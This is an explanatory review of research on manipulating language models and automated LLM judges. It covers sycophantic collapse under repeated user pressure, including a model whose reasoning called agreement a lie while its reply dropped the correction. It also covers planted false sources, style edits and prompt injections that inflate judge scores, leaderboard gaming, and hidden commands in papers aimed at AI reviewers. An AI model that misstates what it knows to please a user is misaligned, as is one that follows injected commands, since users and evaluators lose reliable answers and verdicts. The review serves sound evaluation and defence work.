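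Models resisted pressure better on stereotypes than on facts. Tang and colleagues suggest that this reflects training, because developers penalise models for endorsing stereotypes but don't specifically train them to defend a fact against a persistent user. A reply can also be bad without the benchmark counting it as a collapse. One reply stopped short of endorsing a stereotype about a country's people but advised a traveller to act as if it were true.

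An attacker could automate this kind of pressure, since the user in the experiment was already a program. The program was more effective when it responded to what the model had written. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% of the false-fact conversations had collapsed by turn 5, compared with 20% when the challenges came from a fixed script. Replacing the simulated user with a weaker model lowered the collapse rate at turn 25 from 92% to 75%. The simulated user also had to follow rules that an attacker could ignore, such as never pretending to agree.

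The model's position weakened most often after emotional appeals (44%), compared with 22% after plain objections and 20% after appeals to logic. However, the simulated user chose each tactic after reading the model's previous reply, so it may have used emotional appeals when the model's position was already weakening. Assigning the tactics at random would show whether the emotional appeals themselves caused the difference.

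Some models write out reasoning before they reply. That reasoning still contained the correct fact in 76 of DeepSeek V4 Pro's 92 collapses on false facts and in 26 of the 52 by Claude Sonnet 5 for which reasoning was available. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie and that it would add a corrective note, but its reply left the note out. Tang and colleagues take such cases as evidence that the models weren't simply persuaded. That seems right for the traffic lights, but in other cases the model might have mentioned the correct fact only to dismiss it.

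An adversary could write a false sentence about traffic lights without help, so there is little reason to raise twenty-four objections to get one from a model. Repeated objections are more useful for getting the model's endorsement, because its last reply can look like a conclusion it reached by itself. Each test conversation ended when the model first gave in, so the results don't show how often it would have corrected itself on the next turn, but an adversary who only wants a screenshot doesn't need the model to stay convinced.

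### A false statement on request

An adversary who wants false text can also just ask for it. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, tested whether models would write medical claims that contradicted facts they could state correctly. They chose 50 drugs, from very common to fairly rare, each with a brand name and a generic name. Earlier work had shown that the models could match the names almost perfectly. The researchers then asked for a persuasive letter telling people that one version had newly discovered side effects and that they should take the other instead. Both names refer to the same drug, so the request made no sense.

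GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini wrote the letter for all 50 drugs when asked to warn against the brand-name version. Llama 3 8B wrote it for 47. Llama 3 70B refused most often, but only 21 times. Swapping the two names gave similar results.

These requests are less absurd than they seem, because a manufacturer can contaminate a batch of a brand-name drug while the generic version remains safe. The researchers' examples of reasonable requests included real drug recalls. A model might have treated the letter as a notice about such a problem, but the request didn't mention one, and a careful writer would have asked whether there was one.

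The study didn't test an adversary, and its main example is a patient who doesn't know that acetaminophen and Tylenol are the same drug. Its results still apply to malicious use more directly than those of the other studies here, because a dishonest user can send the same words as a confused patient. If the rest of the conversation is also the same, the model can't tell the two users apart.

Changing the prompt helped a good deal. With explicit permission to refuse, GPT-4o rejected 31 of the 50 requests and GPT-4 rejected 32. With an added instruction to recall first how the two names were related, GPT-4o and GPT-4 each rejected 47 and correctly explained why. Llama 3 8B also began to refuse, but usually without giving the reason.

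An adversary who writes the prompt will leave those sentences out. The company running the chatbot could add them to the chatbot's standing instructions, or the developer could train the model to behave as if they were there. The researchers trained GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B on 300 examples of well-explained refusals. GPT-4o mini then rejected all 100 similar requests about cancer drugs that weren't in the training examples, compared with 12 before training. It also became more cautious about reasonable requests, and fulfilled 15 out of 20.

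All five models date from 2023 and 2024, so the compliance rates may not describe current models. The benefit to an attacker is also limited, since anyone who can describe a misleading letter can probably write one. A model mainly saves time, which matters most to someone who wants hundreds of versions. A capable attacker might also avoid claims that contradict well-known facts, the only kind Chen and colleagues tested. They expect models to be even worse at resisting subtler falsehoods.

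### Claims planted in text that the model reads for someone else

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that sycophancy is partly a side effect of models revising their answers when a prompt contains new information, which is useful when a user supplies a missing fact or a search finds a recent one. On this account, factual sycophancy happens when a model gives an unsupported claim too much weight. Researchers also often attribute sycophancy to training that rewards user approval. If that were the only cause, an attacker who wasn't the user would gain little from it.

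Researchers tested two GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, along with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly and added a sentence supporting a wrong option. The sentence attributed that option to the user, an acquaintance, an expert, a reference work or several independent sources. In another version, the model called a lookup tool that returned the wrong answer.

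Models followed the user more often than they followed an acquaintance, but they followed apparently credible sources far more often than either. When the user and a source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the answer from the source that the prompt presented as more trustworthy.

The researchers also tested whether the audience mattered by telling the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. In both cases, they told the models that the score depended on accuracy alone. The user's false belief shifted the answers by about the same amount either way, although separate checks showed that the models could tell the two situations apart and act on the difference. An attacker may therefore be able to influence a model sorting documents with no user reading its output as easily as one chatting with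 a customer.

An attacker may also find it easy to make a source look reliable. In another version of the test, the prompt stated how often the source had been right, and the models followed the source more often as that figure rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. An attacker could make up this figure, and the models had no way to check it.

Better reasoning wouldn't necessarily help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a question has ten options. A model gives its own answer an 80% chance of being right and divides the other 20% equally among the remaining nine. A source that is right 90% of the time then names one of those nine. If the source's mistakes are also equally likely to fall on any wrong option, the odds of its answer against the model's are

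(0.022 × 0.9) : (0.8 × 0.011)

or about 2.25 to 1. A perfect reasoner who believed the 90% figure would switch. Had the source been right only half the time, the odds would have been 4 to 1 in favour of the original answer. So a false track record can mislead a model that weighs evidence correctly, and the defence has to include checking where the track record came from.

It may be hard to make a model resist false claims without making it ignore true ones. In a test that mixed false claims with helpful corrections, Claude Sonnet 5 accepted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and a credible source's 98% of the time. Claude Opus 5 accepted them 21% and 27% of the time, respectively. Half of the user's suggestions were right, so the 78% and 21% figures don't measure how often the models were fooled. Opus 5 would be harder to mislead with a planted claim, but it would also ignore many reliable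 corrections.

Experiments on two small open models suggest that sycophancy and willingness to accept credible corrections depend partly on the same numerical settings. Researchers found the 1,000 settings, out of billions in each model, that contributed most to sycophantic answers, and set them to zero. The models then yielded less to users but also accepted fewer corrections from experts, reference works and tools, while their general abilities barely changed. When the researchers searched again using only claims from credible sources, about a third of the settings they found were the same, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original search with different examples.

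Shapira and colleagues found no consistent sign that the change also reduced flattery or excessive approval of users' actions. Together with Vennemeyer and colleagues' results on praise, this suggests that a fix for planted claims might do little to reduce flattering endorsements.

None of these tests simulates an attack through a web page. In most of them, the claim was in the user's own message, as when someone mentions what a professor told them. The lookup tool is closer to a web page and was among the most influential sources, but it was presented as an official way to get the answer. An ordinary page has less authority and usually competes with other search results. But a user reporting the tool's answer swayed most models nearly as much as the tool itself, so a page that claims to quote a trusted database might have some of the database's influence.

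The conflict test also doesn't show what happens when a user states the truth and a planted page contradicts it, because both the user and the source were always wrong. A correct user might have an advantage, because the model's own knowledge would support them.

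## How can an answer be written to win over an automated judge?

Making an answer longer, adding formatting or citing a source can often raise the score an automated judge gives it, even if the answer is no more correct. Most of these changes have small effects on their own, and judges differ in which ones they reward. But a program that tries many changes and keeps the ones that work has raised scores by one to two points on a nine-point scale. Some leaderboards correct for length and formatting, but these corrections cover only the features they measure.

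### Scoring one answer and comparing two

MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 questions, uses *single-answer scoring*, in which the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 requests, uses *pairwise comparison*, in which the judge compares each model's answer with that of a fixed baseline model, a version of GPT-4. A model's *win rate* is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer to the baseline's.

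How much a contestant can gain from style depends on the judging method. An answer that scores 8 out of 9 can rise by only one point, however much the judge likes its style. In a pairwise comparison, style can decide a close contest but should matter little if one answer is clearly worse. Al Masoud and colleagues point out that judges also favour answers because of the order in which they appear. Organisers can largely cancel that effect by randomising the order or by running each comparison twice with the answers swapped.

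Leaderboards use automated judges because collecting human votes is slow. A new model typically needs weeks or months to get enough votes, while an automated benchmark can rank it soon after release (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024, *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*). A high early rank is good publicity, which gives a company a reason to tune its model to the judge.

Peer review is a newer use of automated judges. Developers also use them instead of human raters in preference training. This can go wrong even if nobody is cheating, because training pushes the model towards whatever the judge overrates.

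### Length bias and its correction

AlpacaEval's designers randomised the order of the answers from the start but didn't correct for length, because the human raters they had studied shared the judge's preference for longer answers. After the benchmark became a public leaderboard, it turned out that models could exploit this preference in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a contestant could raise its win rate by changing only the instructions to its model. Models were asked to answer either as concisely or in as much detail as possible. The baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary answers is 50% by definition. It fell to 22.9% with the concise instruction and rose to 64.3% with the detailed one. The detailed instruction also raised Claude 2.1 from 15.7% to 24.4%, well ahead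 of a version of GPT-4 that had been level with it. Some of the extra detail was probably useful to readers, but these are large changes for models whose knowledge stayed the same.

Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were the same length. It uses a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from several factors:

chance of winning = logistic(quality gap + φ × tanh(length gap) + question effect)

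The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability. The quality gap is how much better the model is than the baseline overall. The length gap is the difference between the two answers' lengths, divided by the standard deviation of those differences, and φ is how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function levels off, so once the length gap is large, widening it further has little effect. The question effect accounts for the baseline being better at some requests than others.

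Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is somewhat worse than the baseline, with a quality gap of −0.4, and that φ is 1. The question is an average one, so its effect is zero. The model's answer is longer by one standard deviation, and tanh(1) is about 0.76. The model's chance of winning is

logistic(−0.4 + 0.76) ≈ 59%

To correct for length, we drop the middle term:

logistic(−0.4) ≈ 40%

After the correction, a model that had looked better than the baseline looks worse. If its answer had been two standard deviations longer, its uncorrected chance of winning would have risen only to 64%. The leaderboard averages the corrected chance over all 805 requests.

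The correction greatly narrowed the range of the baseline model's win rate, to between 41.9% with the concise instruction and 51.6% with the detailed one. Other models kept some of the advantage from the detailed instruction, which still raised Claude 2.1's win rate from 25.3% to 30.3%.

The correction also changed the leaderboard rankings. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose 20 places. The biggest falls were among openly available models trained on preferences. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with those models having exploited the judge's preference for longer answers. Their developers may not have intended this, since training on a similar judge's preferences could have had the same result.

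### Gaming the correction

A contestant who knows how the correction works can try to exploit it. The regression estimates the effect of length, φ, separately for each model, from the verdicts on that model's own answers. Suppose a contestant cuts its model's weak answers to a few characters and leaves the best ones at about the baseline's length. The model then loses almost every time its answer is short, so the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts that the model would win often if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

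Dubois and colleagues tried this by truncating answers from GPT-4. The truncated answers had a raw win rate of 3.7%, which a simple version of the correction raised to 25.9%. Adding a penalty that discourages large values of φ lowered the corrected figure to 12.2%. The intact GPT-4 models they list all had corrected win rates above 30%, so the original answers would have scored better under either version. However, a simpler method, which averages results separately for answers longer and shorter than the baseline's, would have raised the truncated answers' win rate by about 41 points.

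Correcting for length also brought AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models closer to the ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. The correlation between the two rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement could be partly chance (p = 0.07). A ranking that agrees with human voters can still have a length bias, because people can favour long answers too.

Whether a judge should ignore length is also debatable. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* divides the win rate into desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness and doesn't depend on length, and information mass, the amount of information in the answer, which does. In its experiments, length affected judges by changing the amount of information. If so, some longer answers win because they contain more information, and a correction that treats all length as padding will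 penalise them. A contestant's padding is also somewhat harder to detect, since a word count can't distinguish it from useful detail.

A high score from a judge may be weak evidence of an answer's other qualities. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2025) found that judges' preferences didn't correlate with more concrete measures of alignment, which is roughly how well a model does what its developers intend. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* reports that correcting for length also improved reward models, by an average of about three points across 33 of them on a standard benchmark.

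### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena shows people answers from two anonymous models and asks them to vote for the better one. The voters are human, but the site's organisers faced much the same problem as AlpacaEval's. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post from the research group behind the site, introduced a correction called *style control*. It extends the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each contestant a strength and predicts results from the difference:

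chance that A beats B = logistic(strength of A − strength of B + style effects)

The style effects cover an answer's length and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For each feature, the organisers divide the difference between the two answers' values by the sum of those values. A gap of 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The organisers then put the features on a common scale and use the votes to estimate the style effects and the models' strengths together.

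Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Between two equally strong models, an answer one unit longer on the common scale, with the same formatting, would win about 56% of the votes, while an answer with one unit more of lists would win about 51%. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists. Much of the apparent preference for lists may therefore be a preference for length.

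These small advantages mattered because many models had similar scores. When LMSYS controlled for style, Grok-2 mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th, and the leading model stayed first.

LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational. An answer that explains its reasoning step by step may be both longer and better, and the regression can't fully separate length from quality. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the analysis with emoji count and a five-level measure of how positive an answer sounds. LMArena acknowledges that a positive tone may also go along with better answers, so the same caution applies.

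### The same reply to every question

Zheng and colleagues tested whether a model has to answer the questions at all to win over an automated judge. They built a program they call a *null model*, which returns the same text for every request. A human reader would presumably never prefer its output.

The researchers first tried persuasion, using ChatGPT to write dozens of replies that praised themselves as, for example, accurate, relevant and complete. With GPT-4 as the judge, these replies won less than 1% of comparisons. The researchers then wrote a reply that made the judge mistake which parts of the text it was supposed to compare. This reply had a length-controlled win rate of 76.8%. Adding text found by an automated search to the start raised the rate to 86.5%, while the best verified result from a real model at the time was 57.5%. The search used a public set of requests, so the reply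 worked without access to AlpacaEval's own questions.

The null model exploited the format of the evaluation more than any stylistic preference of the judge. It belongs with prompt injection, which the first section distinguished from exploiting a tendency. The contrast with the self-praising replies shows that the judge wouldn't accept just any confident text in place of an answer.

The correction for length was designed to stop one way of gaming the benchmark, but it raised this reply's score. Before the automated search, the reply had a raw win rate of 59.5%, and the correction added 17 points because the text was short. An organiser who read even one of these entries would see that something was wrong, although Zheng and colleagues expect that a determined cheat could write subtler ones.

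### Searching for the edits that work

*Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) describes BITE, a program that takes a real answer and changes only how it is presented. BITE uses a small language model to make eight kinds of edit, each based on a published finding about judges' biases. It can make the tone more cheerful, add a made-up citation, pad the text, claim that the answer is popular, insert an irrelevant fact, add formatting, rearrange the content as structured data, or add an emoji.

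BITE has to learn which edits raise a particular judge's scores. This is a *contextual bandit* problem, like that of a gambler dividing a limited number of plays between the slot machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. For each edit, BITE predicts the gain in score from the question and the current answer, then adds a bonus if it has little experience with that edit in similar cases. It applies the edit with the highest total, sends the result to the judge, and updates its predictions. It works from the three best answers found so far and stops after 25 queries.

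The researchers tested five judges on questions from AlpacaEval and a similar benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto. The attack success rate, which they define as the share of answers that scored higher than the original, exceeded 65%. Scores rose by one to two points on a nine-point scale.

BITE also worked on factual questions, where style should matter least. Yang and colleagues compared it with two simpler methods given the same number of queries. One repeatedly rewrote the answer for fluency and clarity, and the other picked edits from BITE's list at random. They counted a success here only if the score rose by at least one point or the verdict changed in the contestant's favour. Having the list helped much more than learning how to choose from it. On AlpacaEval's factual questions with single-answer scoring, rewriting succeeded 78.3% of the time, random edits 94.8% and BITE 96.0%. In pairwise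 comparisons the rates were 49.5%, 64.7% and 69.5%.

Some of BITE's success may be luck. Automated judges can score the same text differently on different readings, and BITE keeps the best score from 25 tries. If a judge added a point by chance in one reading out of ten, an unchanged answer would have a 93% chance of gaining a point at least once in 25 readings. The researchers don't report a control that resubmitted the original answer. Repeated rewriting had the same number of tries, so the gap between it and BITE is better evidence of a real effect than the total rise in BITE's score.

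BITE also raised scores more than several prompt injections did, though this comparison is less fair because each injection had only one attempt. An OpenAI tool for detecting injections flagged all the injected answers and none of BITE's, as one might expect, since BITE's edited answers contain no commands to the judge.

### Which part of the attack does the work in peer review

Yang and colleagues also tested BITE on a benchmark of machine-learning papers written by AI models. They ran the simpler methods too, so we can divide the total gain into parts.

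| Judge | Start | Repeated rewriting | Random edits | BITE | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.67 | 6.84 | 7.31 | 7.63 | 1.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.28 | 6.59 | 7.18 | 7.44 | 2.16 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.01 | 6.37 | 6.43 | 6.50 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.90 | 8.17 | 8.34 | 8.38 | 0.48 |
| o3-mini | 7.43 | 7.53 | 7.53 | 7.67 | 0.24 |

With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, rewriting for clarity raised the average score by 1.17 points. Random edits from the list raised it by 0.47 points more than rewriting did, and the learner added another 0.32. An author who only asked a chatbot to polish the text repeatedly would have got about 60% of the learner's total gain without knowing anything about judges' biases.

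Gemini 2.5 Flash shows the same pattern, with a slightly larger total gain. Scores from the other three judges rose much less. For o3-mini, random edits did no better than rewriting, and the full attack raised the score by a quarter of a point. Llama 3.3 and o3-mini started with high scores, which left less room to rise, but Qwen3's scores started near DeepSeek-R1's and still rose only half a point. The learner adds at most about a third of a point for any judge. That is similar to the spread in the scores, so its real contribution may be smaller.

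It is not entirely clear whether the program edited papers or reviews of them. Yang and colleagues present the test as a warning that authors could inflate the scores of their submissions, but they describe generating reviews of the papers and then editing those reviews. If the program edited reviews, the results show that style affects how a judge scores a review, which is weaker evidence about papers. Authors don't normally review their own papers, and a paper is much longer than a review, so a few edits might make less difference to its score.

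An author would also need 25 scores, but a conference usually gives one decision. The researchers imagine that many conferences might one day share a review system, which would let someone learn its preferences over several submissions. A contestant who knew which commercial model the organisers used could practise on it privately, although the organisers might give the judge different instructions.

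### What judges share and where they differ

Yang and colleagues used a regression to relate changes in each judge's scores to changes in 18 features of style. Nearly all the judges gave higher scores to longer answers and to answers with more italics, but they often differed on other features. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 gave higher scores to answers with more special characters, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 gave them lower scores. The italics result may partly reflect other changes to the answers, since the formatting edit could make these at the same time as it added italics.

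Answers that fooled the judge they were tuned to usually failed when Yang and colleagues tried them on other judges. Answers tuned to Qwen3 transferred best, while Qwen3 was hard to fool with answers tuned to other judges. Yang and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained other models on text from Qwen3, passing on its preferences, but they didn't test this.

Luck may explain some of the failures. If an answer was chosen because one judge happened to score it too high, we shouldn't expect another judge to do the same. Having the original judge score the answers again would show how much of the advantage was real. Still, the judges' opposite reactions to special characters suggest that their preferences do differ, and a contestant who doesn't know the judge has less to exploit.

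Style control barely changed the inflated scores, which on AlpacaEval's single-answer test averaged 8.55 before the correction and 8.57 after it.

### Did the edited answers really mean the same?

Edits that made an answer better would deserve a higher score, so Yang and colleagues tried to show that the edits hadn't changed the meaning. They asked GPT-5 to rate the similarity of the edited and original answers from −1 to 1. Padding and structured data scored 1.000, emojis 0.986, a cheerful tone 0.887 and a made-up citation 0.717. They also used a program that turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. The average similarity between original and final answers was above 0.9.

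These checks don't rule out the possibility that the edits really improved the answers. The numerical comparison mostly detects whether two texts cover similar things, so a clearer explanation could score as highly as an emptier one. GPT-5 rated each kind of edit separately, but a final answer might combine several. Headings can also make an answer easier to use without changing its meaning, and a reader might reasonably prefer that version.

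The low rating for the citation, by contrast, supports the researchers' case, because a reference to a book that doesn't exist makes an answer worse and any extra points it earns are undeserved. The edits that add an irrelevant fact or an invented claim of popularity also support it, since neither helps the reader. But these changes in meaning contradict the researchers' description of the edits as preserving meaning.

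In another, more direct test, they had a model rewrite the original and edited versions of each AlpacaEval answer to remove the style. The edited answers' average score fell from 8.55 to 6.67, close to the stripped originals' 6.29. Most of the gain therefore came from something that rewriting could remove. This was probably style, but the rewriting might also have removed a useful example or explanation.

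Part of the peer-review gain could be deserved. Rewriting for clarity added 1.17 points for DeepSeek-R1, and such rewriting may well improve a text. The further 0.79 points from the listed edits are harder to justify. To settle whether either gain is deserved, people who know the subject could rate the original, polished and edited versions without knowing which was which.

### Labels that leave the answer unchanged

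Attaching a label to an answer avoids the problem because it leaves the answer's wording unchanged. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) added sentences about who had written each of two answers, or when, then swapped the labels and asked the judge again.

On 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and the second was labelled 1950, and 42% of the time when the dates were reversed. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 58% and 42%. GPT-4o also favoured answers attributed to an expert over those from an unknown source. Some other differences were only three or four points, which could come from as few as three or four changed verdicts and may not mean much.

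The judges had to give a reason for each choice. They cited qualities such as clarity and completeness but never mentioned a label, so an organiser who checked the explanations for bias would have seen no sign of it. Yang and colleagues had a similar problem when they asked another model to spot manipulated scores from the judges' explanations. On AlpacaEval, it flagged about 80% of cases whether or not BITE had edited the answer.

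### What happens inside a biased judge

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of such effects in the judge's internal activity. They took 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and added seven kinds of cue to the answers, including a named source, a claim of popularity, an academic citation and a statement about the author's social identity. Each cue had a favourable and an unfavourable version. Four of the seven left the answer's text unchanged. Two rewrote its prose, and people confirmed that the quality stayed the same.

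The judges penalised unfavourable cues much more than they rewarded favourable ones. Across seven judges, unfavourable cues lowered scores by an average of 0.36 to 0.94 points on a 10-point scale, while favourable cues raised them by 0.02 to 0.24 points, excluding two kinds that tended to backfire. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, a note that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful lowered its score on all nine benchmarks. A note that most had found it unhelpful lowered it by much more, about 1.6 points on average. Among the favourable cues, only a statement that someone had carefully revised the answer clearly raised this judge's scores, by about 0.8 points.

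These results suggest that a contestant would gain more by attaching a bad label to a rival's answer than by praising their own, but few contests would allow this. The small gains from single cues don't necessarily conflict with BITE's gains of one to two points, because BITE can combine edits, drop any that backfire, and benefit from choosing the best of many scores.

The researchers recorded the judge's *hidden state*, the long list of numbers that each layer of the model passes to the next. They compared the hidden states for the same answer with and without a cue. For each kind of cue, most of the change at a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B lay along three to five directions, which are combinations of numbers that rose and fell together.

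Adding the main direction for a cue to the hidden state of an unlabelled answer made the judge score it as if the cue were there. Subtracting the direction from an answer that had the cue returned the score nearly to its original level. Random changes of the same size had at most a tenth of the effect. The direction for a different cue had less than half the effect of the matching one but much more than a random change, so the biases seem to be partly separate and partly shared.

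The experiment shows that changing these numbers is enough to produce or remove the bias, but the bias may normally work through other mechanisms too, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. The steering tests covered three unfavourable cues, so they are better evidence of unfair penalties than of undeserved praise. The researchers examined the internals of only three models, all open and of modest size.

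The same directions helped predict when a judge would lower a score unfairly. On three benchmarks that the researchers hadn't used to find them, a simple predictor had an AUC of 0.82, meaning that, given one answer whose score fell and one whose score didn't, it would identify the affected one 82% of the time. A language model that read only the text had an AUC of 0.63, and guessing would give 0.5. But the predictor needs access to the judge's hidden state, which providers of commercial models generally don't offer.

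## Who does this outside research, and to what end?

At least one company has tuned a chatbot to please the voters on a public leaderboard, and some researchers have hidden commands for AI reviewers in their papers. Neither practice quite matches the experiments in the previous sections, because the leaderboard voters are people and the hidden commands are a form of prompt injection. In the laboratory, rewording a text can make a language model judge it more favourably. Many people would gain from doing this, but it is hard to distinguish from ordinary editing.

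The evidence is strongest where the people involved have admitted what they did or left the text where others could find it. An obvious incentive is weaker evidence, and an experiment shows only that a method could work.

### The Llama 4 version on Chatbot Arena

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and submitted a version of one, Maverick, to Chatbot Arena. It ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. People who tried the public version soon noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the leaderboard version.

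LMArena, which runs the site, published more than 2,000 of the contests so that anyone could compare the answers. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes Maverick's answers as consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. The year before, LMSYS had found that longer and more formatted answers tended to win votes. In a statement quoted on Simon Willison's blog (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then tested the public version, and AiNews reported that it did worse than several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

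Meta didn't deny the tuning. It called the submission a version optimised for chat and said it experiments with many versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the site's rules didn't specifically forbid customised models and that the submission's name included the word "Experimental".

We know that Meta tuned a model to suit a leaderboard's voters, but it is less clear that the company deliberately exploited their taste for length and emojis. The two versions may have differed in more than style, so we can't tell from the gap between them how much style contributed. Because the voters were human, Meta benefited from human preferences that automated judges share, rather than from a tendency of a language model.

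### Choosing the best of many private versions

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) described a less visible way to climb the same leaderboard. Companies could test unreleased models on the site under anonymous names, then release one and leave the other scores unpublished. By the researchers' count, Meta tested 27 private versions and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. Meta's total was 43 when versions on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images were included. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose own models compete on the site.

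Each score comes from a limited number of votes, so picking the best of many versions can raise a score through luck alone. BITE's 25 tries could have this effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scores of 27 equally good versions vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average, or about 60 points too high if the standard deviation is 30.

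The size of the advantage from testing many versions of a model is disputed. In simulations, Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 points from testing 20. These figures must assume different spreads of scores, since testing more versions should produce a larger gain. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. On the usual scale for such ratings, an 11-point lead means winning about 52% of contests against an otherwise equal model, while a 100-point lead means winning 64%.

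Singh and colleagues also ran a test on the live site, submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that can discard the lower score benefits from the noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

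LMArena argues that any lasting gain must come from a better model and that helping companies find their best version is good. New votes do remove gains due to luck, but they wouldn't remove an advantage from style, because the new voters presumably like long, cheerful answers as much as the old ones did. A company that picks from 27 versions by counting votes will favour whatever pleases voters, whether or not it intends to.

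The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues call the arrangement undisclosed and say it favoured a few large companies. LMArena says it published its policy in March 2024 and any company can test as many versions as the site has capacity for. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first replies skipped over the cherry-picking. In its longer response, LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, the new model's score would be marked as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. LMArena's policy, as updated in September, limits the leaderboard to generally available models (LMArena, 2025).

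LMArena has confirmed the private testing. It is plausible that companies used it to find the most pleasing style, but this is an inference, since their reasons for choosing one version over another aren't public.

Another of Singh and colleagues' results does concern an automated judge. They trained a model on a mixture of examples and varied the share that came from Chatbot Arena. As that share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark scored by a language model, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited gains on other tasks. LMArena objects that this result is not evidence about human votes. It does suggest that companies with more Arena data could do better with such a judge, although the model may simply have become better at answering the sort of question Arena users ask.

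### Hidden commands in submitted papers

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reporters found 17 preprints, papers posted online before peer review, with white or tiny text instructing AI reviewers to be favourable (Smithsonian magazine's *Some researchers are hiding secret messages in their papers*). Most came from computer science departments at 14 universities in eight countries, according to The Decoder (2025).

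In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, the psychologist Lin (2025) searched for similar phrases and found 18, all of them commands. Ten were for a positive review only, three for a recommendation to accept the paper, and two for both. The other three specified an outline for the review, including which strengths to praise and which trivial faults to mention. Seven papers used the same words, which suggests that authors copied them from one another. *Cientistas ocultam comandos de IA em artigos para obter boas avaliações*, an article in the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante, traces the practice to a social media post by an Nvidia researcher in November 2024.

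Lin found no examples in published, peer-reviewed papers at the time, but one has since been found. In November 2026, the publisher Taylor & Francis retracted a biomechanics article whose data availability statement contained such a command. The authors confirmed that they had put it in the revised manuscript, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by journal after investigation*. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes a preprint containing another command, in the same colour as a graph, that was absent from the journal version. Authors can remove the text after review, so there are probably other cases that haven't been found.

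It is unclear how often the commands worked. Lin cites an experiment in which injected text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. In Lin's own tests, however, the hidden text made no difference when the reviewer explicitly asked the model for criticism.

Conference organisers have provided better evidence that hidden text affects real reviews. At ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, they hid instructions in every submission to catch reviewers who broke its rules on language models. The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026) reports that this identified hundreds of reviewers. The organisers then rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because of violations by 398 reviewers who had also submitted papers (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). At another conference, NeurIPS 2026, the hidden instructions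 told models to include telltale phrases. Getting a model to add a stock phrase is probably easier than changing its verdict, but these traps show that some reviewers give submissions to a model and pass on what it writes.

Some authors defended themselves with the same argument. Waseda University defended the practice as a response to reviewers who use AI, while a professor at KAIST, a South Korean university, called it unacceptable and said one paper would be withdrawn. Lin replies that a real trap would use a neutral instruction, such as to review a different paper, and that all 18 commands helped the author. The organisers of ICML 2025 took a similar position in a statement that Willison (2025) quoted. They compared a hidden request for praise to offering a reviewer a bribe, which is misconduct even though the reviewer isn't allowed to accept it, and said that hidden text meant only to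 detect AI use was acceptable.

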